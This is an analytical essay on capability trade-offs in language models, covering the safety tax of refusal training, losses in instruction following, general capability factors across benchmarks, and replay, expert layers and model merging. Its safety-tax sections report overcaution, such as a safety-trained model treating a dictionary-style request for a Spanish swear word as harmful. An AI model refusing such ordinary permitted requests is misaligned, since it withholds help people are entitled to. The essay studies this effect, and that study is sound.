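Training models to refuse harmful requests can lower their performance on ordinary tasks. Researchers call the loss an alignment tax, or a safety tax when it comes from safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Merging models worked best of the remedies the study tested.

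*SAVeR²* (2026) measures the safety tax by the change in a model's reasoning score, J(θ) − J(θ₀), where J(θ₀) is the score before safety training and J(θ) is the score afterwards. There is a tax only if the change is negative. This definition is more useful than the survey's, which assumes that the tax "inevitably" happens.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the change in s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, after fine-tuning it in five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They used two versions of the data: DirectRefusal, which had short, fixed reasoning before each refusal, and SafeChain, which had long reasoning. They then tested the models on mathematics and science, and on 1,000 harmful questions.

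| Stage of training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain instead | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model much safer, but left it worse at reasoning than before any reasoning training. SafeChain reduced accuracy less, but it also prevented fewer harmful answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

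Unlike the behaviours in the guessing example, solving an equation and refusing to help a poisoner are responses to different prompts, so a model can do both. In LIMO, another of the models tested, SafeChain lowered the score on GPQA, the science test, from 49.5 to 41.4 without improving safety, as harmful answers rose slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%.

SafeChain did the least damage to a model from the DeepSeek family, which had also produced the SafeChain data. That model lost about 1 point on GPQA. Huang and colleagues suspected that training a model on text similar to its own does less harm. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by having a model reword the safety data before training on it. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, which initially had a reasoning accuracy of 57.8%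 and gave safe responses 38.3% of the time.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, model's wording | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, model's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewording avoided 77% of the reasoning loss with DirectRefusal, 58% with R1-ACT and 20% with STAR-1, with little or no loss of safety. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that a model forgets less when it stays close to its original outputs. But even the best reworded version left the model 9 points below its original score.

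After training on the original R1-ACT data, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Most of the test's questions have ten options, so random guessing would score around 10%. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer, so some of the loss probably wasn't a loss of reasoning.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, preserved most of the models' reasoning ability by making the update smaller. They trained three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal, using LoRA updates of rank 1, the simplest kind. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, such an update has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The models became about as safe as with full fine-tuning, and their scores in mathematics, science and coding stayed close to the originals, with a few dropping slightly and others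 rising.

LoRA worked well for preserving reasoning, but not for preserving the ability to follow instructions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman theorize that small updates spare only skills that depend on many independent directions in the parameters, as they think reasoning does. A simpler reason may be that refusing a request is the opposite of following it.

Other work disputes that a loss is inevitable. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning consistently improved both safety and reasoning in models with up to 8 billion parameters. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which had models write their own safety data, also reports a good balance between the two.

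The real conflict between helpfulness and refusal is over borderline requests. One of Huang and colleagues' harmful prompts asks for the "f word" in Spanish, which a good dictionary would include. Before safety training, the model answered correctly, and they counted this as a violation. After SafeChain training, it neither refused nor got the word right. A model can't both answer helpfully and refuse, but a developer could resolve the conflict by stating its policy on swearing in the prompt, much as a test can state its scoring rule.

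### Solving the problem and obeying the instructions

Reasoning training can also make a model worse at following instructions. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three added instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas or writing only in lower case. The best of the 23 reasoning models they tested, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions in 50.7% of the prompts.

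Across the 23 models that Fu and colleagues tested, those that solved more problems without added instructions also tended to obey instructions better, with a correlation of about 0.77. This mostly goes against their claim that models that reason more effectively often struggle to comply. However, the correlation could hide a trade-off within each model, as with the developers who had different budgets.

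They also found that models seldom solved a problem and obeyed its instructions in the same response, and took this as a sign of a trade-off between the two. But low success rates on each would produce the same pattern without a trade-off. One of the models, a DeepSeek version of Llama, solved 36% of the problems and obeyed the instructions in 22%. If the two were unrelated, it would do both in 8% of cases, only solve the problem in 28% and only obey the instructions in 14%.

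Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained several small Qwen models on mathematics in different ways. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training on mathematics | Obeyed all instructions | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Fine-tuning on another model's solutions | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
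| The same with a small reward for format | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Fine-tuning halved the share of prompts in which the model obeyed, a drop too large to be due to chance. In the last row, however, mathematics accuracy nearly doubled while the model obeyed in only six fewer prompts out of 420. The other three models obeyed in at most 10% of prompts before fine-tuning, so their rates could not fall much, and most of their changes were small enough to be due to chance.

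Long reasoning may be part of the problem, because it puts more text between the instruction and the final answer. Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, its mathematics accuracy rose from 36.1% to 40.0%, and the number of prompts in which it followed the instructions fell from 72 to 71. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, its accuracy was 39.8%, and it followed the instructions in only 60 prompts. The model trained with the longer limit was worse on both measures, so it wasn't on the Pareto frontier.

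Qwen3-32B followed the instruction in 59.3% of prompts, up from 43.8%, when the instruction was repeated at the end of its reasoning, with no change to its parameters. Many of its failures therefore came from not applying an instruction it could follow. But its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The reminder may not have caused all of that drop, because the method also inserted the word "Wait" to make the model reason for longer.

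Most of these instructions don't conflict with mathematics, since a proof written in lower case can still be correct. An instruction conflicts more directly when it concerns the reasoning itself, for instance by limiting its length. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested such instructions on several openly available models and found that fewer than 25% of their reasoning traces complied.

### Qwen's two modes

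A model that reasons at length before answering should respond to a question differently from one that answers immediately. Alibaba's Qwen team first put both behaviours in one model. According to Qwen's documentation, each Qwen3 model released in April 2025 could switch between a thinking mode for hard problems and a non-thinking mode for ordinary chat. Like a stated scoring rule, the switch indicates which behaviour the model should use.

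In July, the Qwen team "decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode", according to a statement quoted by Nebius (2025), a cloud company that offers the models. To get the best possible quality, the team would train Instruct and Thinking models separately. It released both versions of the largest Qwen3 model, which has 235 billion parameters. The Thinking version "supports only thinking mode", according to Qwen's page for it.

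If a switch removes the conflict, it is a little surprising that separate models were better. The switch may have worked imperfectly, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model still wrote words like "wait" and "hmm" in its answers with thinking turned off. Training both modes together may also have caused the kind of interference found between chat and mathematics. The statement includes no figures that would confirm either explanation, and the July models had other changes, such as longer reasoning in the Thinking model.

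Qwen extended the split to smaller models within days. In *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, the programmer Willison (2025) described the split as a reversal of Qwen's April policy and noted that the 30-billion-parameter Thinking model came out a day after the Instruct version. He asked both models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and was surprised that the Thinking model did so much worse. Its reasoning covered each part of the picture carefully, but the result looked something like a grey snowman. This is only one drawing, but it suggests that a model trained solely to think isn't better at everything.

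With separate models, either the user or a program must also choose which model gets each prompt.

### Lost ability or changed habits

A lower score can mean a model can no longer do something, or that it still can but usually doesn't. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two separately. They divided tests from 28 benchmarks into three groups, covering what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. They then trained seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical material and compared each with its original version.

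These are the relative changes after fine-tuning on a mixture of legal and general examples, averaged over the models in each family.

| Group | Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can do | Knowledge, mathematics and coding | Stable | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Does by default | Answering prompts that lack a question | Little change | −17.5% | −54.9% |
| Does by default | Covering the expected points | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
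| Does by default | Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Does by default | Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Follows the rules | Obeying instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

In Llama and Gemma, habits changed far more than knowledge. The table can't be turned into a percentage split between the two, because a 36% cut in length and a 4% loss of accuracy are different kinds of quantity, and Thede and colleagues don't attempt one. They note that some of these changes may be welcome. A lawyer might prefer shorter answers with fewer emojis.

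The result in the second row depends on how refusals are scored. Thede and colleagues cut the last 100 tokens from long prompts, which removed the question, and counted a refusal to answer as a loss. By that measure, Gemma got much worse, though someone who shares Kalai and colleagues' worries about bluffing might think it had improved.

Thede and colleagues reversed some of the changes by training the fine-tuned models further with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Llama's coverage of the expected points rose from 14.1% below its original level to 4.8% above it, and its loss in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. The model had probably kept these abilities after fine-tuning, although it may also have relearned some of them from the pairs.

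Other declines look like real losses of competence. Llama's scores on multilingual tests fell by as much as 29.4% after fine-tuning. Gemma's 11.3% drop came mainly from mathematics and coding. Formatting errors can't easily explain the mathematics losses, because CapTrack has fallback checks for answers its usual rules can't match.

Larger models didn't consistently lose less, whether in ability or in habits. The clearest exception was citing sources, where the smaller models did worse.

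## Evidence that capabilities improve together

Thede and colleagues, like most of the researchers in the last few sections, trained existing models further and looked for losses in performance. But when separately built models are compared, one that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at coding and general knowledge too, which we wouldn't expect if every gain in one domain required a loss in another. This is the strongest evidence against a general trade-off, though it can't rule one out.

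### One factor behind many benchmarks

Researchers usually summarise these patterns with principal component analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. Each later component captures as much as possible of what remains. With ten unrelated benchmarks and many models, the first component captures about 10% of the variation. If scores on all ten were perfectly correlated, it would capture 100%.

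Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied this method to 77 models from 21 families, all without post-training. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, arithmetic, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three about 97%. The first component was roughly an average of all the scores, even though the sample included models trained specifically for code, such as StarCoder.

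The components also predicted performance on tasks outside the original benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent carrying out multi-step tasks. This method predicted performance better than formulas based on compute or parameter count, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

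Earlier researchers disagreed about how many factors explain performance. Ilić found a single factor that explained 85% of performance on two leaderboards, while Burnell and colleagues found three that explained 82% on another set of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement partly to sets of tests that cover too little of what models can do.

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, repeated the analysis with newer benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component captured about half of the variation, and its main weights were all positive and fairly similar. Many models had no score on some benchmarks, so Epoch estimated the missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have made the scores look more alike than they are.

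The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests of agents and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models all came from Anthropic, while the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

Epoch AI found a similar pattern when comparing pairs of benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

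### Bigger budgets raise every score

Suppose three small models score (3, 5), (4, 4) and (5, 3) on coding and writing, and three large ones score (7, 9), (8, 8) and (9, 7). Among models of the same size, each extra point in coding comes with one point less in writing, so the correlation is −1. But across all six models, the correlation is about 0.71. The first principal component would capture 86% of the variation, more than Ruan and colleagues found in real models.

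Coding and writing improve together when a developer moves from a small model to a large one, but not when it changes how it trains a model of a given size. Someone who saw only the six pairs of scores would miss the second case. The positive correlations between human abilities also don't show whether those abilities improve together when a person's training changes.

Training compute explains much of the general factor in real models. Ruan and colleagues found that within each model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which accounted for more than 90% of its variation. Epoch also warns that comparing models from different years inflates correlations. For example, METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank the same way on almost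 any test.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analyzed 19 models with scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval (programming), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). The first component captured 90% of the variation in scores, and the ten correlations between benchmarks averaged 0.82. To try to remove the effect of time, Krakauer then subtracted from each score the value expected for the model's release date. All ten correlations stayed positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still captured 77% of the variation.

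If the large models in the example had all come out later than the small ones, the same adjustment would have turned their positive correlation negative. The real correlations stayed positive, so a trade-off as strong as the one in the example seems unlikely. However, release date is an imperfect proxy for budget, because developers often release small and large models in the same month. Comparing models trained with equal compute would be a better test, but developers of leading models seldom disclose how much they used.

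Krakauer also argues that there are trade-offs underneath the general factor, because seven of the ten correlations were negative after he removed the first component, with an average of −0.24. But with five benchmarks, this method almost guarantees an average of about −0.25, whether or not there is a trade-off. The benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so removing the component leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero, and if one is above zero, others have to be below it.

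The differences between pairs are more informative. After the adjustment, MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, but GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. Krakauer interprets this as a split between reasoning and routine execution. It might also be a split between hard tests and easier ones. Once models get nearly everything right on GSM8K, further progress shows up only on the harder tests, which can produce a negative correlation without the models getting worse at arithmetic.

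The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to his finding that the general factor has weakened over time. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven released over the next six months, and 64% among four released after that. He suggests that newer models are becoming more specialised. But with only four models and four benchmarks, the first component would capture around 60% of the variation on average even if the scores were random and unrelated, so very little can be concluded from the 64% figure. Krakauer also warns that his samples are small.

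### One ability or many separate efforts

Epoch describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, which developers do because their customers want all of the abilities. AlphaGo resembled the contingent world because it was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models resembled the deep world because training them to predict ordinary web text made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks.

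Neither world requires a trade-off within the model. In the contingent world, work on coding would use some of the developer's budget but leave the model's mathematical ability unchanged. This is close to Altman's explanation for GPT-5.2's prose.

Epoch sees Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. However, Claudiness's negative weight on mathematics doesn't show that training for agents harmed it. As the second component, Claudiness must be at right angles to the first, whose weights are positive, so it must have both positive and negative weights.

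By 2026, Epoch was using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to follow general progress and compare domains. The index uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) to put models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the basic formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1, a model at 150 should score 50% and one at 160 should score 73%.

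The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes a single general capability, so a rising ECI isn't evidence that one exists. The better evidence is how closely the formula's predictions match real scores. The index's median correlation with individual benchmarks is 0.90, although the lowest is 0.46, and some agreement is inevitable because the index includes those benchmarks. Epoch AI also cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its domain.

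Epoch can also calculate a model's level from its mathematics or software engineering scores alone. Epoch's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reported that, across most generations, Anthropic's models had been stronger in software and weaker in mathematics than their general level suggested. Recent models still had the software advantage, but in mathematics Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general level, a smaller gap than in earlier models.

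If stronger coding had caused weaker mathematics, the two should have lasted together. They didn't, which suggests that Anthropic had given mathematics less attention, though its newer models may also have had larger budgets. The index can't show whether mathematics and coding have improved equally fast, because Epoch scales both to rise at the same overall pace.

### Leading models with different strengths

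Trade-offs are easier to find by comparing models of similar overall ability, since differences in budget are less likely to hide them. In September 2026, OpenAI published a table comparing GPT-6 Astra with its rivals, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions in many subjects) | 57.2% | 65.0% |
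| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 65.7 |

Astra leads Fable by 9.8 points in research mathematics and trails it by 7.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a pattern like that of the large models at (9, 7) and (7, 9) in the earlier example. In that example, neither model can improve at one skill without losing some of the other, but OpenAI's table doesn't show that this is true of Astra or Fable. OpenAI may have put more effort into mathematics, chosen different data or given the model different tools for the exam. Vellum points out that OpenAI also funded FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

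It is unclear whether Fable or Astra is better overall. Fable leads on the general index in OpenAI's table, but the two tie at 53 on a later version of that index, according to a comparison by Improvado, a marketing software company. Astra scores higher on Epoch's index. When two models are this close, their ranking can depend on which benchmarks are used.

Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor at OpenAI, at least keeps the developer the same. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, found that Astra scored 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from Sol's 40%, and 69% on a test of business workflows, up from 60%. On another test, Astra's analysis was better than Sol's but its presentation was worse. Astra also scored about 45 Elo points lower than Sol on a version of GDPval, the test of knowledge work. Under the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Sol's work about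 56% of the time.

Astra's loss in presentation quality resembles the complaint about GPT-5.2's prose. Without a controlled experiment, it is just as hard to tell whether the loss was a necessary trade-off or OpenAI neglected presentation.

Models' relative strengths kept changing in November, when several companies released new models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which repeats the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 beat Claude Opus 5.5 on almost every capability tested. But it scored 51.4% on AutomationBench, behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%. Leading models still have different strengths, but new ones tend to improve in most domains at once.

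### Specialists against generalists

If trade-offs were severe, we would expect specialists to beat generalists with similar resources. In a 2025 paper on competitive programming, OpenAI reported that its general reasoning model o3 beat o1-ioi, a version of the earlier o1 model specialised for programming contests. The result shows that general progress can overtake a specialist, but o3 was also a newer model, and a specialised version of it might have done better still.

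Protein structure prediction, AlphaFold's speciality, is the usual counterexample, because ordinary text gives a language model little practice at it. The competition between specialised and general systems may matter less than it seems, because a general system can run AlphaFold as a tool, as a biologist does.

Specialising a small model can improve its performance on a narrow task. In *R1-RE*, Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to identify how two phrases in a sentence are related, for example that counselling is a treatment for depression. They used two datasets, one about mental health and one public.

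| Model | Accuracy on the mental health data |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 35.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on the mental health data | 88.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the mental health data | 90.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on the public data | 65.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the public data | 49.8% |

Both copies trained on the mental health data easily beat the general models, which had no training on it. When trained on the public data instead, the copy that used reinforcement learning only matched GPT-4o, and the fine-tuned copy did much worse. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are old models, so the copies' lead over current models may be smaller.

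A specialist model can also do worse than a general one on a task that looks closely related to its specialty. *DocMIDE* (Wang, Wong and Tang, 2026) compared models that read images of documents. Qianfan-OCR, a document specialist, scored 85.8 out of 100 at converting pages into structured text, while Qwen3.5-4B, a general model, scored 61.8. But when the answer wasn't printed on the page and the model had to derive it, for instance by adding eleven rows of a mortgage statement, Qianfan-OCR got 45.7% right and Qwen got 70.8%. The models differ in more than specialisation, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, but it shows that a specialist's advantage can be limited to a narrow range of tasks.

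### When training on one task improves others

Experiments that test the same model before and after training avoid the problem of unequal budgets. In one example of positive transfer, Huan and colleagues' reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved coding, science and instruction following. Dai and colleagues ran a similar check on their relation-extraction models.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Instruction following (IFEval) | Science questions (GPQA) |
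|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 72.3 | 29.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 75.4 | 73.0 | 29.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.8 | 71.9 | 27.2 |

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning improved performance on all three benchmarks. The gains are too small to be sure of that, since 1.8 points on MATH-500 is nine problems out of 500. A safer conclusion is that the model learned its new task without any visible loss. Fine-tuning taught the task equally well but lowered all three scores, though only the drop in mathematics was substantial.

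Wang and colleagues report much larger gains from only 50 worked examples. Their method, DocMIDE, teaches a model to derive values that aren't printed in a document. It first fine-tunes the model to list the evidence it needs before calculating, then uses reinforcement learning to reward correct evidence, intermediate steps and answers. They applied it to Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B and also gave the models three tests that the training didn't target.

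| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | InternVL before | InternVL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deriving unprinted values (the trained task) | 70.8% | 95.9% | 13.5% | 82.6% |
| Converting pages to structured text (OmniDocBench) | 61.8 | 77.1 | 76.2 | 70.2 |
| Questions about charts (ChartQAPro) | 15.8% | 50.5% | 30.2% | 26.6% |
| Questions about documents (DocVQA) | 81.9% | 92.7% | 76.9% | 78.9% |

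After DocMIDE training, Qwen improved on all three outside tests, and its score on chart questions more than tripled. But Qwen was probably already capable of more than its original 15.8% on those questions, because BLOCKIE, a system that transcribes a page and passes the text to the same Qwen model, scored 42.0% without DocMIDE training. The training may therefore have improved how Qwen works through the questions more than its knowledge of charts.

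InternVL is the exception. It learned the new task and gained 2.0 points on document questions, but lost 6.0 points at converting pages and 3.6 on chart questions. Wang and colleagues call this a "minimal trade-off", which seems to understate the 6.0-point loss, though they don't report how much scores vary between runs.

InternVL got worse on the two tests where it had started well ahead of Qwen and improved on the one where it had started behind. Perhaps the training moved both models towards a similar way of reading documents, which improved on Qwen's original method but partly replaced a better one in InternVL. InternVL also started at 13.5% on the trained task, so it had far more to learn, and the larger change may have disrupted more of its existing skills. Wang and colleagues gave both models the same number of examples and the same training settings, so whether page conversion improved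 or declined depended on the starting model.

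## Ways to add a skill without losing another

To protect old skills, developers can change what a model trains on. InternVL, for example, might have stayed good at converting pages if its new training had included some page conversion. Developers can also give different skills different parameters, or adjust the parameters that skills share, as in gradient surgery, CARE-RL and resetting individual neurons. These methods require extra memory, computing power or engineering work, and some only replace one trade-off with another.

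### Replaying old data

Replay means mixing examples of old skills into the training for a new one, so that each update also reflects the old skills' gradients.

In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1, training on the new skill alone raised the old skill's loss by 0.505. With replay, the old skill's gradient opposes changes to the first parameter much more strongly than changes to the second. If the new skill's loss still has most of the weight, the parameters change by about 0.002 and 0.198 instead of 0.1 each, and the old skill's loss rises by only about 0.02.

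Ding and colleagues recovered nearly all of the lost score by briefly training on mathematics again, a kind of delayed replay. But replay is unreliable when skills conflict. Cai and colleagues trained a Qwen model on chat and mathematics throughout, and it still scored 9.9 points lower on chat than the chat specialist.

If old training data makes up a quarter of every batch, training has to run a third longer to cover the same amount of new data. The developer also needs access to the old data. A company that fine-tunes someone else's published model seldom has it, though it can use the original model to generate substitute examples.

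Replay takes more computation in reinforcement learning, because the model has to attempt the old tasks again and something has to grade the attempts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, gives some idea of how much. Xiaomi trained its model on coding, general, visual and cybersecurity tasks in a single run, so there was no earlier stage of reinforcement learning to forget. Each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, and a program kept the share of each kind of task stable. This training cost $2.6 million for the larger of two models, and generating and grading attempts used 56.5% of the computation.

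The larger model's score on DeepSWE, a coding test, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during the run. Xiaomi also reports steady gains on tests of workflows, visual coding and cybersecurity. All of these tests resemble tasks in the run, so they don't show whether the model got worse at something else, such as creative writing.

Replay can prevent a good deal of forgetting, but it means splitting each batch between examples of old and new skills. Training for longer eases this trade-off but uses more compute.

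### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large block of the network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router. For each token, the router scores the experts, and only the few with the highest scores process it. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where x is the token's activations, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ is the router's weight for that expert, and the sum covers only the chosen experts. The name is a little misleading, because developers don't normally assign experts to subjects. The router and the experts learn together whatever division of work lowers the loss.

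Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that has 309 billion parameters but uses only 15 billion of them per token. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 experts, 8 of which process any given token. Using all 309 billion parameters would take about twenty times as much computation per token.

Adding parameters mainly helps when the trade-off comes from limited capacity. MiMo-V2-Flash's base model scored 20.6 on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, while Kimi-K2, with about 1 trillion parameters, scored 35.3. On the broader MMLU test, the two were only 1.1 points apart. Xiaomi attributes the gap in knowledge to its model having fewer parameters, which fits Roberts and colleagues' suspicion that storing facts uses a lot of a model's capacity.

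The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports a similar pattern in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its 1.6-trillion-parameter base model scored 55.2 on a verified version of SimpleQA, a factual test, while its 284-billion-parameter base model scored 30.1. The two were within a point of each other on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But the smaller model slightly beat the previous generation's 671-billion-parameter model on the factual test, so size alone doesn't determine the score.

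The layers may also reduce interference. If code tokens go to experts 1 and 2 and poetry tokens go to experts 3 and 4, an update from code doesn't change the poetry experts. But the division isn't guaranteed to be this clean, and every token still passes through the same attention blocks. Neither company's figures isolate this effect, because their models also differ in size and training data.

This design requires more memory rather than more computation per token. At one byte per parameter, MiMo-V2-Flash takes up 309 gigabytes, even though each token uses only about 5% of the parameters. The design also takes extra engineering. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in the loss to extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. Whenever a jump occurred, DeepSeek chose experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters, which added about 20% to the running time while in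 use.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes another problem, which arises during reinforcement learning. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them can send the same token to different experts, so the update changes parameters that didn't produce the attempt. DeepSeek records each token's route during generation and reuses it in training. Xiaomi froze the router for MiMo-V2.6.

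### Merging specialists

A developer can also train specialists separately and combine their parameters afterwards. If θ₀ stands for the parameters of the base model they all started from, and θᵢ for those of specialist i, the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀)

The difference θᵢ − θ₀ is what training changed in specialist i, and λᵢ is the weight given to that change.

Suppose training a coding specialist changes two parameters by (2, −1), and training a writing specialist changes them by (1, 3). Merging these changes with weights of 0.5 gives (1.5, 1), which raises the second parameter by 1 even though coding training lowered it by 1. If the changes had been (2, 0) and (0, 3), weights of 1 would have preserved both, but weights of 0.5 would still have halved them.

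Merging specialist models needs almost no compute, and the result is no larger than one specialist. But merging adds no capacity and doesn't resolve conflicts between the specialists, so performance can suffer. When Cai and colleagues averaged their Qwen specialists, the merged model kept its skill at mathematics, but its chat performance collapsed. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) uses merging only as a starting point for further training, which seems safer.

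### KALAVAI

In *KALAVAI*, Kumaresan (2026) kept the specialists separate and trained a router to combine their predictions, rather than averaging their parameters. The main experiment started from a checkpoint of Pythia-410M, a small language model with 410 million parameters, saved 7% of the way through pre-training. Kumaresan trained one copy on code, one on science and one on fiction, for 2,000 steps each, then trained the router for 500 steps on text from all three domains.

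In the fused model, all three specialists process every token, and the router weights their predictions. For comparison, Kumaresan trained a single model on an equal mix of the three domains for 6,000 steps, which matches the specialists' combined training. These are the losses on text that none of the models had seen (lower is better).

| Model | Code | Science | Fiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
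| Base model | 2.087 | 2.892 | 2.974 | 2.651 |
| Code specialist | 1.879 | 2.909 | 2.977 | 2.588 |
| Science specialist | 2.174 | 2.557 | 3.061 | 2.597 |
| Fiction specialist | 2.102 | 2.890 | 2.219 | 2.404 |
| Specialists' parameters averaged | 2.014 | 2.732 | 2.711 | 2.486 |
| Fused model | 1.879 | 2.557 | 2.219 | 2.218 |
| Joint training | 1.964 | 2.639 | 2.083 | 2.229 |

Kumaresan calls the specialists' decline outside their domains catastrophic forgetting, but most of the declines were slight. The science specialist declined most, with a loss 4.1% higher than the base model's on code and 2.9% higher on fiction. The code specialist was 0.6% worse on science, and the fiction specialist was 0.7% worse on code and very slightly better on science.

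Averaging the parameters kept only about a third of the specialists' improvement in code and fiction and about half in science, while the fused model kept all of it. The fused model's average loss was 7.7% lower than the best specialist's, but the specialists were easy to beat on this measure because each had trained on only one of the three domains.

The comparison with joint training is much closer, with the fused model ahead by only 0.47% on average. The fused model did better on code, by 4.3%, and on science, by 3.1%, but joint training had the lowest loss on fiction, 6.1% below the fused model's. The fiction result contradicts Kumaresan's claim that the fused model, unlike joint training, achieves the best available quality in every domain at once.

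The joint model received about as much training in each domain as the specialist for that domain, so the table also shows the effect of training on the other domains. That training made the joint model worse than the specialists at code and science (interference) but better at fiction (positive transfer). Keeping the skills separate prevented the interference, but it also lost the improvement in fiction.

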